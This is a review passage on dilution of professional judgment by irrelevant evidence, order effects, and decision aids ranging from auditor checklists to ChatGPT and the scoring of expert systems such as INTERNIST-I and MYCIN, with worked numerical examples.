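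The auditors in Hackenbrack's and in Hoffman and Patton's experiments averaged at most three and a half years of experience. Shelton's *The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence* (1999) compared audit seniors, who have a few years' experience and supervise the daily work, with managers and partners. Each auditor read one case, with or without irrelevant facts, and judged whether the company was likely to stay in business. The irrelevant facts diluted the judgments of the seniors but not those of the managers and partners.

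Experience may have taught the managers and partners to ignore such facts, or auditors who are good at ignoring them may be more likely to be promoted. Eilifsen and colleagues found no effect of experience in either of their two experiments, although the practising auditors in the second had worked for 8.4 years on average. Even if Shelton is right, audit firms still have a problem, because a senior usually makes the first assessment of fraud risk. A manager or partner reviews it, but starts from a conclusion that irrelevant facts may already have influenced.

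Perry's own experiment asked 149 auditors and other accounting professionals to rate the risk of errors in the amounts that customers owed client companies. After reading irrelevant facts, the participants lowered their ratings of high-risk clients and raised their ratings of low-risk ones. Averaging predicts this, but matching can also explain it, since irrelevant facts would make a client less similar to both a typical risky company and a typical safe one.

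### Wood's checklist experiment

Hackenbrack suggested, as did Hoffman and Patton, that a decision aid might reduce dilution by directing auditors to the relevant facts. Wood suspected that an aid would increase it. A checklist of warning signs in effect describes a typical fraudulent company, so an auditor who fills it in may rely more on matching the client to that description. Some facts that don't match, such as a strong board of directors, are real signs of honesty, but others, such as a cancelled holiday, are irrelevant. An auditor who only checks whether facts match the list may treat both kinds as evidence of honesty and therefore rate the risk too low.

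Wood tested this in the Wordsworth experiment. The 140 seniors came from four of the largest audit firms and averaged 38 months' experience. Wood varied whether the auditors saw the six irrelevant facts, whether they had the checklist, and whether the client showed strong or weak signs of fraud. This 2 × 2 × 2 design made eight groups of 15 to 20 auditors. In the high-fraud version, the chief executive's relatives held four of the seven board seats, and much of the managers' pay depended on aggressive sales goals. In the low-fraud version, six of the seven directors came from outside, and the managers received fixed salaries.

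Auditors in the checklist group received the checklist before the file and filled it in as they read. All the auditors then rated the likelihood that the accounts were materially misstated because of fraud, from 0 (much lower than normal) to 9 (much higher than normal). Wood measured dilution as the average rating without the irrelevant facts minus the average rating with them.

| Client and aid | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added | Dilution |
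|---|---|---|---|
| Low fraud, checklist | 5.58 | 4.82 | 0.76 |
| Low fraud, no checklist | 5.61 | 5.37 | 0.24 |
| High fraud, checklist | 7.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| High fraud, no checklist | 6.07 | 6.60 | −0.53 |

Across the two clients, dilution averaged 0.63 with the checklist and −0.15 without it. The difference was significant in a one-tailed test (t = 1.767, p = .040), which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Wood concluded that the checklist makes dilution worse.

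The evidence that irrelevant facts lowered auditors' ratings more with a checklist than without one is fairly weak. A two-tailed test would give a p of about .08, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 1.6 points. There is reasonable evidence, though, that irrelevant facts lowered the ratings given by auditors with a checklist. Neither of the two comparisons among these auditors was significant by itself, even in a one-tailed test (p = .071 for the low-fraud client and .064 for the high-fraud one). But the combined fall of 0.63 has a standard error of about 0.30, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, which gives a two-tailed p of about .04.

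The unaided auditors' ratings are the main reason for doubt. Wood expected these auditors to show dilution, as in the earlier experiments, but they showed none overall. With the high-fraud client, they even rated the risk half a point higher when they had the irrelevant facts. No theory of dilution predicts this rise, and it was not significant (p = .106), so it may well be due to chance. Yet it accounts for about a third of the average difference in dilution between aided and unaided auditors. Without the rise, that difference would have been 0.51 instead of 0.78, and the one-tailed p would have been about .12.

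The ratings for the high-fraud client could also mean that the checklist made auditors more alert to fraud when the file contained only relevant facts, and that the irrelevant facts cancelled this benefit. With only relevant facts, auditors who used the checklist gave an average rating of 7.00, and those without it gave 6.07. With irrelevant facts included, the averages were almost the same, at 6.50 with the checklist and 6.60 without it. In an earlier experiment by Pincus (1989), auditors with a questionnaire rated the risk of a fraudulent client lower than auditors without one, the opposite of Wood's result with only relevant facts.

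Wood writes that the checklist "impaired judgment", but a fictional client has no correct rating. A lower rating may be an improvement for the low-fraud client, which unaided auditors rated well above the middle of the scale. Judgment can also be measured by how well the auditors separated the two clients. With irrelevant facts in the file, checklist users' ratings of the high-fraud and low-fraud clients differed by 1.68 points, and unaided auditors' ratings by 1.23. With relevant facts only, the gaps were 1.42 and 0.46. The checklist users' advantage is too small to be statistically reliable, but these figures don't suggest that the checklist made them worse at telling a risky client from a safe one.

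There is little direct evidence for the matching mechanism either. After the task, the auditors rated how much each irrelevant fact would affect their assessment. Nearly all the average ratings rounded to zero, except those for the hiring of a consulting firm, which some groups took as a slight sign of honesty. If checklist users counted the other facts in the client's favour, they either didn't realise it or no longer believed it a few minutes later. Wood also predicted more dilution with the high-fraud client, reasoning that auditors who sensed danger would follow the checklist more closely. Dilution among checklist users was slightly smaller with that client, but the difference was not significant.

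### ChatGPT and expert systems

A checklist leaves the user to combine the answers, while a program can also pick out the relevant facts or propose a rating. Sari and Noviyanti (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Fraud Risk Assessment in Auditing*, tested whether ChatGPT protects auditors from dilution. They expected it to, partly on the basis of Wood's study, which they cite as showing that decision aids reduce dilution, but Wood found the reverse.

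Their participants were 66 Indonesian auditors on an online training course. One group of 35 read only relevant information about a client, such as its debts and cash flow. The other 31 also read irrelevant information. Without ChatGPT, the first group rated the risk of fraud at an average of 8.00 out of 10 and the second at 6.42, a significant difference (p = .007). With ChatGPT, the averages were 8.91 and 7.97. Sari and Noviyanti found no significant difference between them and concluded that ChatGPT had neutralized the dilution effect.

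The numbers do not support that conclusion. With ChatGPT, a gap of 0.94 remained, about 60% of the original 1.58. Sari and Noviyanti called it insignificant after a test that compares all four averages at once and corrects for the number of comparisons. For the ratings without ChatGPT, they used an ordinary t-test on two averages. The same kind of test on the ratings with ChatGPT gives a t of about 2.6 and a p of about .01, so by that standard dilution was present both with and without ChatGPT.

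The gap might still have been smaller with ChatGPT, but the analysis meant to test this seems to contain an error. Testing whether the gap changed takes a single comparison, which should have one degree of freedom, but the published test has 27. Its sums of squares also exactly match those of a variable that codes 35 people as 1 and 31 people as 2. The analysis therefore seems to have used each auditor's group as the outcome instead of the auditor's rating.

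The design also has problems. Sari and Noviyanti describe four separate groups, but the group sizes are the same with and without ChatGPT, and their account of the procedure suggests that the same auditors rated the client first alone and then with ChatGPT. If so, part of the change may come from thinking about the case a second time. Both averages also rose toward the top of the scale. The group with only relevant information started at 8.00 and had little room to rise, which by itself would narrow the gap. A program that recommended a high rating for every client would have produced this pattern without filtering out any irrelevant facts.

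Some of the supposedly irrelevant facts may have been relevant. They included the retirement of the head of internal audit and pay cuts linked to budget targets. An auditor could reasonably think that either affects the risk of fraud, in which case a different rating would not be evidence of dilution.

In one experiment from a doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University, Lombardi tested whether an expert system reduces dilution when less experienced auditors assess the risk of fraud. Some participants also thought aloud as they worked, with or without the system, and Lombardi used these records to identify what helped to reduce the bias. Thinking aloud is a more direct way to investigate the mechanism than asking auditors afterwards which facts mattered, since it can show them counting a harmless fact in the client's favour as they do it. However, it can also change how people think, because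 they have to state reasons they might otherwise have skipped.

An expert system should do better than a checklist because it combines the answers by fixed rules, so a fact that appears in none of the rules cannot affect its conclusion. Wood similarly suggested that the checklist should calculate a first risk rating from the boxes the auditor has ticked. According to Perry, Eining and colleagues found that auditors with an expert system assessed fraud risk best, and that auditors with a statistical model did better than those with a checklist or no aid. But this result is about performance in general and doesn't show that less dilution was the reason. The auditor still reads the file and makes the final decision, so irrelevant facts can still affect how the auditor adjusts the program's rating.

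### Attempts to reduce dilution

Eilifsen and colleagues tried giving auditors probabilities as counts of cases, which people often find easier to handle than percentages. In their task, a firm has found fraud at 10 of every 1,000 clients. A database flags 8 of the 10 fraudulent clients and 95 of the 990 honest ones, so only 8 of the 103 flagged clients, about 8%, are fraudulent. The same problem is much harder in percentages (a base rate of 1%, a detection rate of 79% and a false alarm rate of 9.6%). Eilifsen and colleagues reasoned that counts would leave people with more mental capacity for sorting relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

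In the first experiment, 108 graduate students, 70 of them practising auditors, estimated the risk before and after reading three non-diagnostic facts. People who worked with probabilities lowered their estimates by an average of 10.2 percentage points, and people who worked with counts by 3.8 (one-tailed p = .038). The benefit of counts came from facts favourable to the client, which lowered estimates by 25.4 points with probabilities and 8.3 with counts. With neutral and unfavourable facts, the format made no significant difference.

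How much the format helped depends on the scale used to measure it, because the two groups started from very different estimates. Among people who read favourable facts, the average estimate fell from 70% to 44% with probabilities and from 26% to 17% with counts. These falls are similar as shares of the first estimate, at 36% and 32%. The difference is clearer in odds, which better measure how people weighed the evidence. The averages imply that people treated the favourable facts as if they had a likelihood ratio of about 0.35 with probabilities and 0.61 with counts, instead of 1.

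However, the favourable facts may have deserved some weight. For example, the client had an internal audit department whose head reported to the board's audit committee. The managers classified facts that did not point to fraud as non-diagnostic, even if they pointed to honesty, so their classification doesn't show that the favourable facts were irrelevant.

The second experiment avoided this problem by using facts with no plausible connection to fraud, such as lower property taxes and generous staff benefits. The 110 participants barely reacted to them. After favourable facts, the average estimate rose by 0.9 percentage points among participants using probabilities and fell by 0.5 among those using counts. Eilifsen and colleagues took this as further support for counts, but the slight dilution occurred among the people using counts. The difference was also less certain than the published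 p of .006 suggests, since the F of 2.611 reported with it corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .05. Overall, the format had no significant effect. The contrast between the experiments fits Seth's idea that people can ignore facts that are obviously irrelevant. Participants also read the irrelevant facts last in both experiments, and the order of evidence can itself change a judgment.

A simpler remedy is to warn people. Kemmelmeier (2004), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, ran three experiments with a total of 259 people and told some of them to distinguish relevant facts from irrelevant ones. The instruction did not reduce dilution, which disappeared only when people removed the irrelevant facts before making the judgment. Kemmelmeier counts this against the conversational explanation. If people used irrelevant facts only because they assumed the experimenter considered them relevant,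 the instruction should have corrected the mistake. Perry gave some participants excerpts from the US audit regulator's standards, which should have reminded them what to look for, but the excerpts had no consistent effect on dilution. Another possible remedy is to train people to ignore a particular cue, but its success depends on the feedback they receive.

Kemmelmeier's result suggests that a decision support system should let users remove irrelevant facts from the screen before they decide, since labelling those facts as unimportant may do little. Wood similarly proposed that a senior fill in the checklist and a manager who is less prone to dilution make the assessment. Neither tested these arrangements in working systems. Removing a relevant fact by mistake would also be worse than leaving it diluted by irrelevant ones, because a diluted fact still has some weight in the decision.

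## How the order of relevant and irrelevant evidence affects the user

An order effect occurs when the same evidence, presented in a different order, leads to a different judgment. People show a recency effect when they give extra weight to later evidence, and a primacy effect when they give it to earlier evidence. Neither should occur in Bayesian reasoning. An auditor who multiplies the odds by 9 for a relevant fact and by 1 for an irrelevant one gets the same result in either order.

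Blanthorne and Reneau (2001) tested order and irrelevance together, using a decision aid developed by an international accounting firm. Each auditor used one of four modified versions and then judged whether client banks would stay in business. The versions differed in whether the diagnostic information came early or late and in whether they contained irrelevant information. Judgments were more accurate when the diagnostic information came late and when there was no irrelevant information. The auditors' confidence was unrelated to either feature.

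Most of the dilution experiments with auditors measured only whether distractors influenced judgments, but this one measured accuracy, so it provides evidence of impaired judgment. If auditors misled by distractors feel as sure as the others, a manager reviewing their work can't find the bad judgments by asking how sure they are. But the experiment could have missed a real difference in confidence, so that result is less certain than the two for accuracy.

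Relevant evidence may have helped when it came late because it was fresher in the auditors' memories. Alternatively, irrelevant information may weaken only the evidence that people have already seen, which would leave evidence at the end unaffected.

### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) describes how the second process could work. People hold a current belief and adjust it as each item arrives:

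new belief = old belief + weight × (value of the item − reference point)

The reference point depends on how people treat an item of evidence. If they treat it as an estimate of the answer, they compare it with their old belief. Suppose an auditor initially believes that a bank has a 0.5 probability of failing. The auditor then sees one diagnostic fact with a value of 0.9 and two neutral facts with a value of 0.5 each, and gives each fact a weight of 0.4.

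| Position of the diagnostic fact | Start | After fact 1 | After fact 2 | After fact 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.500 | 0.660 | 0.596 | 0.558 |
| Second | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.660 | 0.596 |
| Last | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.660 |

Neutral facts that come before the diagnostic fact don't change the belief, because it is already at 0.5. Each neutral fact that comes after it moves the belief 40% of the way back to 0.5, so after two of them only 36% of the original change is left. Someone who averaged all three facts at once would also weaken the diagnostic fact's effect, but by the same amount in any order.

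The constant weight is a simplification. In the full model, an item that lowers a belief gets more weight when the belief is higher, and an item that raises it gets more weight when the belief is lower. If the weight is 0.8 times the old belief for a downward step and 0.8 times the distance to 1 for an upward step, the first step in the example still has a weight of 0.4, but the diagnostic-first order ends at 0.541 instead of 0.558 because the neutral facts lower the raised belief by more.

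People can also treat an item as a point for or against a hypothesis. The reference point is then zero, and items have values from −1 to +1. An irrelevant fact has a value of zero, so it causes no adjustment wherever it appears. Under this model, irrelevant facts do harm only if the user treats them as estimates of the answer. A designer might try to prevent this by asking users whether each fact counts for or against the bank's survival. But Kemmelmeier told people to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and this did not reduce dilution, so such a prompt may not help much.

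Relevant facts can still produce an order effect when people treat them as points for and against. Suppose a favourable item raises the belief by its strength times the distance from the current belief to 1, and an unfavourable item lowers it by its strength times the current belief. From a belief of 0.5, a favourable item of strength 0.5 raises the belief to 0.75, and an unfavourable item of the same strength then lowers it to 0.375. In the opposite order, the belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The final beliefs differ by 0.25, which is the product of the two strengths, so strong conflicting items cause the largest recency effects. If all the items point the same way, the order makes no difference, because each item closes a fixed share of the remaining distance.

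Accounting researchers have often used the model to study order effects. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applies it to auditors, who keep revising their beliefs as they gather evidence. The experiments in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) showed recency when the evidence conflicted, and stronger recency when the items were further apart in value, as the model predicts. The effect remained after training to help participants understand the task.

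### Late evidence among doctors and auditors

Doctors give more weight to information they read later, even when the complaint is familiar. *Clinical diagnosis and the order of information* (Bergus, Chapman and colleagues, 1998) surveyed 400 randomly chosen family physicians using a short case about a young woman with painful urination, and 315 returned usable answers. Her history and physical examination pointed to a urinary tract infection, but her laboratory results did not. One group read the history and examination first, and the other read the laboratory results first. All the physicians estimated the probability of an infection after each piece of information.

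Both groups gave an average probability of about 68% after reading the main complaint. Physicians who read the laboratory results last ended at 50.9%, and those who read the history and examination last ended at 59.1% (p = .03). These averages imply that the first group treated the evidence as having a combined likelihood ratio of about 0.50, and the second group 0.69. Both groups read the same evidence, so at least one group's average was wrong, but the experiment can't show which.

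It isn't clear whether professional experience protects people from order effects. In *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994), experience reduced the recency effect among auditors. But Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, found that order affected experienced tax professionals but not inexperienced ones. The complexity of the task may partly explain the conflict. Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2000), in *The effect of experience and complexity on order and recency bias*, point out that the belief-adjustment model predicts recency in complex tasks regardless of experience. In the model, complexity depends on both the amount of information and the familiarity of the task, and earlier studies of experience had concentrated on familiarity.

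Practice with the cues themselves may not help either. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants classified planes as hostile or commercial from two cues, the plane's route and its identification. Order effects persisted even though participants received feedback over a series of trials.

Reviewing the evidence a second time has worked better. Ashton and Kennedy (2002), in *Eliminating recency with self‐review*, found recency when staff auditors judged whether a company could stay in business, the same kind of judgment that Blanthorne and Reneau studied. A simple procedure in which the auditors reviewed their own work removed the effect. Self-review might not remove the effect of distractors, because an auditor who rereads the whole file also rereads the irrelevant facts.

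Users are sometimes right to give more weight to late evidence. A bank's results for the latest quarter are a better guide to its survival than those from two years ago, and people often receive information in roughly the order events happened. *“Order Effects” Revisited* separated the order of events from the order of presentation. Auditors who evaluated undated, conflicting evidence gave more weight to what they read last, although its position did not indicate when the events had happened. Showing the date of each item at least lets users distinguish new events from items that merely appear further down the screen.

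### When the first symptom decides the diagnosis

*Order effects in diagnostic reasoning with four candidate hypotheses* (Rebitschek, Scholz and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments in which early evidence had the most influence on students' diagnoses. The students learned which symptoms each of four chemicals caused. They then saw a poisoned worker's four symptoms one at a time and chose the chemical responsible. Some symptoms pointed strongly to one chemical and weakly to another. Others were unspecific, meaning all four chemicals caused them equally often, so they had a likelihood ratio of 1.

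The most informative symptom sequences supported two chemicals equally and differed only in which one they favoured first. An unbiased group would choose the two equally often. Some students gave only a final diagnosis, while others also rated the likelihood of all four chemicals after every symptom. The table gives the percentage of diagnoses for the chemical favoured first and for the other equally supported chemical.

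| Sequence | Final diagnosis only | Ratings after every symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with a specific symptom | 65 v 35 | 50 v 50 |
| Starts with an unspecific symptom | 62 v 28 | 50 v 44 |
| Sign of a third chemical comes after both | 60 v 22 | 45 v 29 |
| Sign of a third chemical comes before both | 48 v 20 | 42 v 39 |

Students who gave only a final diagnosis clearly preferred the chemical that the evidence favoured first. Rating every chemical after each symptom removed this preference when two chemicals competed, but only reduced it when the case also included a symptom of a third. The last specific symptom also gained influence in these three-chemical cases. Students who made ratings chose the third chemical in 21% of cases when its symptom came late, and in 14% when it came first.

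The second row gives the most direct evidence about irrelevant information. These sequences began with one or two unspecific symptoms, yet the students still favoured whichever chemical the first specific symptom suggested. Irrelevant information at the start did not remove the advantage of the earliest relevant evidence. However, Rebitschek and colleagues did not set out to test this, and the two rows come from different groups of students. The effect of the ratings is also less certain than it looks, because the students who made them attended a different university from those who did not, rather than being randomly assigned.

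Primacy probably arises because people interpret new evidence in favour of the option they already prefer. Miller, DeKay and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, describe how an option that leads early in a decision biases how people evaluate later information about it. This bias could make irrelevant facts harmful in a way that the arithmetic of the bank example does not account for. A doctor who already suspects an infection may take a nonspecific symptom such as pain as confirmation and give it a value above 0.5, when the correct value is exactly 0.5.

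### What favours early or late evidence

The two sets of findings come from different tasks. The family physicians gave a probability after every piece of information, which made them start each time from their latest belief and react to whatever was new. The students who showed the strongest primacy only had to choose one of several causes at the end, so they could keep a favourite through the whole sequence without having to reconsider it.

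Hogarth and Einhorn's model similarly distinguishes simple tasks from complex ones. When people answer only at the end of a short, simple task, they can start from the first item and make one adjustment for all the rest, which gives early evidence more weight. In a complex task they can't keep everything in mind, so they update as they go, even if nobody asks for interim answers, and this gives late evidence more weight. This would explain why late evidence helped the auditors who judged the banks, even though they gave their judgments after using the aid. Irrelevant facts add to the amount of information, so by the same reasoning a cluttered display should make users depend more on whatever they saw last.

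The best position on the screen for the important evidence depends on how the user forms a judgment. Putting it last makes sense for an auditor who revises an estimate while working through a long questionnaire, but a doctor who forms a hypothesis within seconds may need it at the start.

### Diagnostic suggestions before and after questioning

*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial of such suggestions with 297 general practitioners. Each diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or shortness of breath. They first read some background and the reason for the visit, and could then ask for more information. One group worked without support. A second saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions, and had to keep it on the screen for at least 20 seconds. A third saw a list only after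 giving a preliminary diagnosis, and it showed diagnoses that their questions had not ruled out.

The doctors without support were right 63% of the time, those with the early list 69%, and those with the late list 65%. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.31 times as high with the early list as without support (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). The odds ratio for the late list was 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37), which is compatible with no benefit. Kostopoulou and colleagues argue that doctors settle on a few hypotheses almost at once, which influence the questions they ask and how they interpret the answers. But the researchers detected no difference in how much information the three groups asked for or how long they took.

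The trial gives good evidence that the early list helped and weaker evidence that it helped more than the late one. The published intervals imply that the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.19 times as high with the early list as with the late one, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.95 to 1.5. The lists also differed in content, because the late one included only a subset of the early one, which depended on the questions each doctor asked.

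The early list contained 17 diagnoses on average, nearly all of them wrong for the patient, but the correct one was always among them. So the trial shows that early output can help when it is relevant, but not what happens when the list omits the correct diagnosis and leaves the doctor considering wrong ones.

The benefit appeared again under more realistic conditions. In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017), 34 general practitioners each saw twelve actors playing patients, six without the system and six with it. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.3% with the system, and the doctors became slightly more certain of their diagnoses. The session with the system always came second, but accuracy did not significantly improve within either session, so practice probably doesn't explain the gain. The experiment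 had no group with late support, so it doesn't show whether early suggestions are better than late ones.

### AI advice before or after the user's own judgment

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with a version of GPT-4 they had set up to discuss diagnoses with clinicians. Of 70 clinicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis first, and 43 answered first and then consulted it. The AI-first group scored 85% on average. The other group averaged 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The 3-percentage-point difference between the groups' final scores was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues scored separately, clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (p = .026).

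As in the 2014 trial, the late advice differed from the early advice in content as well as timing. Everett and colleagues had told the AI to analyse each case independently, but it tended to repeat what the clinician had entered. In a sample of 58 cases, its output contained all three of a clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% when it had not. The clinicians who answered first may therefore have gained less because they received less new information.

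Both medical trials used advice that was mostly good. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the position of AI summaries whose tone was unrelated to the reviews shown with them. In the preregistered experiment, 278 people rated four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. They rated each product after reading the seller's description, again after an AI summary of customer reviews, and again after four actual reviews. Half saw the summary before the reviews and half saw it after. The researchers edited the summaries by hand to make a positive and a negative version of each. Every participant saw all four combinations of positive and negative summaries and reviews, so a summary's tone did not predict the tone of the reviews.

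One study's statistical model implies that a summary moved attitudes toward its own tone by about 0.89 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews and 0.39 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants said the reviews were more helpful than the summaries, and they often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

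The experiment measured opinions, so it can't show that anyone chose a worse product. It was also reasonable for participants to react to the summary, since they had good reason to think it covered many more customers than the four whose reviews they read. But the result does show a drawback of putting advice first. Doctors benefited from early suggestions that contained the right answer, while a summary with an arbitrary tone influenced shoppers more than twice as much when they saw it early. A designer who doesn't know how often a system's output will be irrelevant can't tell from these experiments which position is safer.

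## How irrelevant early data distort an expert system's analysis

Irrelevant details can also distort an expert system's analysis before the user sees any advice. Many diagnostic expert systems form hypotheses from a few initial findings and use those hypotheses to decide what to ask next. According to *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019), Gorry and Barnett introduced this approach to automated systems in 1968 under the name "sequential diagnosis". An irrelevant finding can cause the program to rank the wrong hypothesis first, and the program may then stop before it asks the questions that would have corrected the mistake.

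### The steps of a consultation

Sherman (1981), in *A Comparative Study of Computer-Aided Clinical Diagnosis of Birth Defects*, compared two medical programs of this kind, INTERNIST and the Present Illness Program. Sherman rebuilt both on one database of birth defects and ran 35 clinical cases through them. Both work in roughly this way:

1. The user enters the patient's initial findings.
2. The program activates the diseases that these findings suggest.
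3. It scores each active disease by how well it matches the findings.
4. It chooses questions that could confirm the leading disease, rule out its rivals or separate the two.
5. It scores the diseases again with the answers, then either asks more questions or concludes that the patient has the leading disease.

Irrelevant findings usually enter at the first step, because a patient may have a symptom unrelated to the illness or a test may give a false result. They do no harm at the third step if they change every score equally, but they distort the ranking if the database wrongly links them to one disease but not another. From the fourth step on, they also affect which evidence the program collects.

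The two programs limit the effect of irrelevant findings in different ways. In INTERNIST, a finding can activate a disease only if the database rates it as at least weak evidence for that disease, so a finding rated as nonspecific activates nothing. The Present Illness Program can also drop a disease it has already activated. For example, it drops achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, if the patient is of normal height. INTERNIST keeps every disease it has activated until it diagnoses the patient with that disease. A wrong hypothesis can still fall in the ranking, but only if the program's questions produce evidence against it or for a competing disease.

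### Combining evidence in any order

A program that multiplies likelihood ratios gets the same result in any order, so a wrong ratio causes the same error whether it comes early or late. Suppose the prior odds are 1/9, a relevant finding has a ratio of 9, and the program wrongly gives an irrelevant finding a ratio of 1.5. The odds end at 1.5 instead of 1 whether the irrelevant finding comes first (1/9 × 1.5 × 9) or last (1/9 × 9 × 1.5).

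The same is true of MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that helped doctors identify the organisms causing infections. MYCIN attached a number called a certainty factor to each conclusion. When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors *a* and *b*, it combined them as

*a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

Two positive certainty factors, *a* and *b*, combine to give *a* + *b* − *ab*, so their order doesn't matter. Factors of 0.4 and 0.3, for example, give 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.12 = 0.58. An irrelevant fact should have a factor of 0, which leaves the total unchanged. If a rule wrongly gives it 0.2, the total rises from 0.58 to 0.664, wherever the fact comes in the sequence.

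Which hypothesis the program pursues also makes no difference if it eventually examines all of them. *Major Lessons from This Work* points out that MYCIN could have gone down its list of 120 organisms and asked for the evidence on each one. The consultation would not have been pleasant, but it "would provide the same diagnoses".

MYCIN could be thorough because its users had already narrowed the problem. Clancey and Letsinger (1981) explain in *NEOMYCIN* that a doctor had to suspect meningitis and order a spinal fluid culture before consulting the program about it. An irrelevant symptom could therefore mislead the doctor before the consultation began.

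Clancey and Letsinger built NEOMYCIN to take over this earlier stage. In the session they print, a four-year-old boy's main complaint is double vision. The program classifies this as a neurological sign, adds meningitis to its list of hypotheses with a certainty of 0.7, and prompts the user for the number of days the boy has had neurological signs. The answer, 13, moves it toward chronic meningitis. The program would have given the same prompt if the double vision had come from an old, unrelated eye problem.

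Even in programs that focus on a few hypotheses, the order in which the user types the initial findings may not matter. Sherman works through an imaginary case for INTERNIST in which one finding fits a whole category of diseases and another fits only two of them. The hypotheses active after the first entry depend on which finding the user types first, but the same five are active after the second. Early data therefore influence the analysis mainly because the program receives them before it chooses its questions.

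*Learning From What You Don't Observe* (2013) describes a program that also learns from what the user leaves out. People who answer an open question about their symptoms tend to mention what they have before what they lack, and severe symptoms before mild ones. If the user has mentioned only a mild symptom, the program can infer that a severe one is probably absent. This usually helps it focus, but it could underestimate the chance of something serious when a user opens with a trivial complaint. The paper suggests that how the program treats opening answers mainly affects the order of later questions and may have little effect on the final diagnosis, but leaves testing this to further experiments.

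### How one irrelevant finding changes the questions

Suppose a machine has stopped because of either a blocked filter or a failed pump. Among such machines, there are four blocked filters for every five failed pumps, so the odds of a blocked filter are 0.8. The user first tells the expert system that someone moved the machine last week. Such moves are equally common with both faults, but the system gives this information a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of a blocked filter.

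The program always asks about the most typical sign of the leading fault, and stops when one fault reaches a probability of 70%. High pressure in front of the filter is twice as likely with a blocked filter as with a failed pump. Vibration is three times as likely with a failed pump as with a blocked filter. This machine has both signs, which are independent given the fault.

| | Correct ratio of 1 | Wrong ratio of 1.5 |
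|---|---|---|
| Odds of a blocked filter after the first fact | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Leading hypothesis | Failed pump | Blocked filter |
| Next question | Does the pump vibrate? | Is the pressure high? |
| Odds of a blocked filter after the answer "yes" | 0.8 ÷ 3 = 0.27 | 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 |
| Conclusion | Failed pump (79%) | Blocked filter (71%) |

A small error in the ratio reversed the diagnosis, even though the user answered every question truthfully. If the program had asked both questions, the odds would have been 1.2 × 2 ÷ 3 = 0.8, and the failed pump would again have been the most likely fault, at 56%. The program would then have needed more evidence before stopping. A designer could reduce the risk by making the program ask at least one question about the second most likely fault before it reaches a conclusion.

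### INTERNIST-I's scoring and choice of focus

INTERNIST-I, developed at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s, covered over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes the program's scoring method. The database rated how strongly each finding suggested a disease (its evoking strength), how often patients with the disease had the finding (its frequency), and how much the finding needed an explanation in any patient (its import). The program converted these ratings into points.

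| Rating | Disease explains the finding (evoking strength) | Patient lacks an expected finding (frequency) | Disease does not explain the finding (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

A disease's score is the sum of these points, plus a bonus if the database links the disease to one the program has already diagnosed. A finding that a disease does not explain may be a red herring or a sign of a second disease. If neither of two diseases explains a finding, both lose the same number of points, so their order does not change.

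The program then groups the highest-scoring disease with its competitors. Two diseases compete if one explains every finding that the other explains. Otherwise, the program assumes that the patient could have both. For the time being, it concentrates on the leading disease and its competitors.

This lets the program disregard irrelevant findings, but it can also disregard useful ones. In one published case, a woman with signs of liver disease had 50 initial findings. The program made chronic hepatitis its leading diagnosis and listed 15 findings as disregarded. They included a history of depression and sharp chest pain, but also high blood ammonia, which can be a sign that liver disease is affecting the brain.

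The program concludes that the patient has the leading disease once it is at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, or immediately if it has no competitors. It then removes the findings that this disease explains and starts again with the rest. It cannot undo a conclusion, even if later evidence contradicts it. It stops when the only unexplained findings have an import of 1 or 2, so trivial findings do not prolong the session.

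Under these rules, one irrelevant finding can change a diagnosis. Suppose diseases A and B both explain three of a patient's findings, each with an evoking strength of 3. The patient also has a relevant finding that only B explains, with an evoking strength of 1 and an import of 3. The last finding is irrelevant because it is equally common in both diseases, but whoever wrote the profile of B left it out. It has an evoking strength of 2 for A and an import of 3.

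| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Three shared findings | +60 | +60 |
| Relevant finding | −10 | +4 |
| Score without the irrelevant finding | 50 | 64 |
| Irrelevant finding | +10 | −10 |
| Score with the irrelevant finding | 60 | 54 |

Without the irrelevant finding, B leads by 14 points. The program treats A and B as competitors, so it asks questions to distinguish them. With the irrelevant finding, A leads by only 6 points, but each disease now explains something that the other does not, so the program no longer treats them as competitors. If A has no other competitor, the program concludes that the patient has A despite the small lead. It then removes the three shared findings, which were most of the evidence for B.

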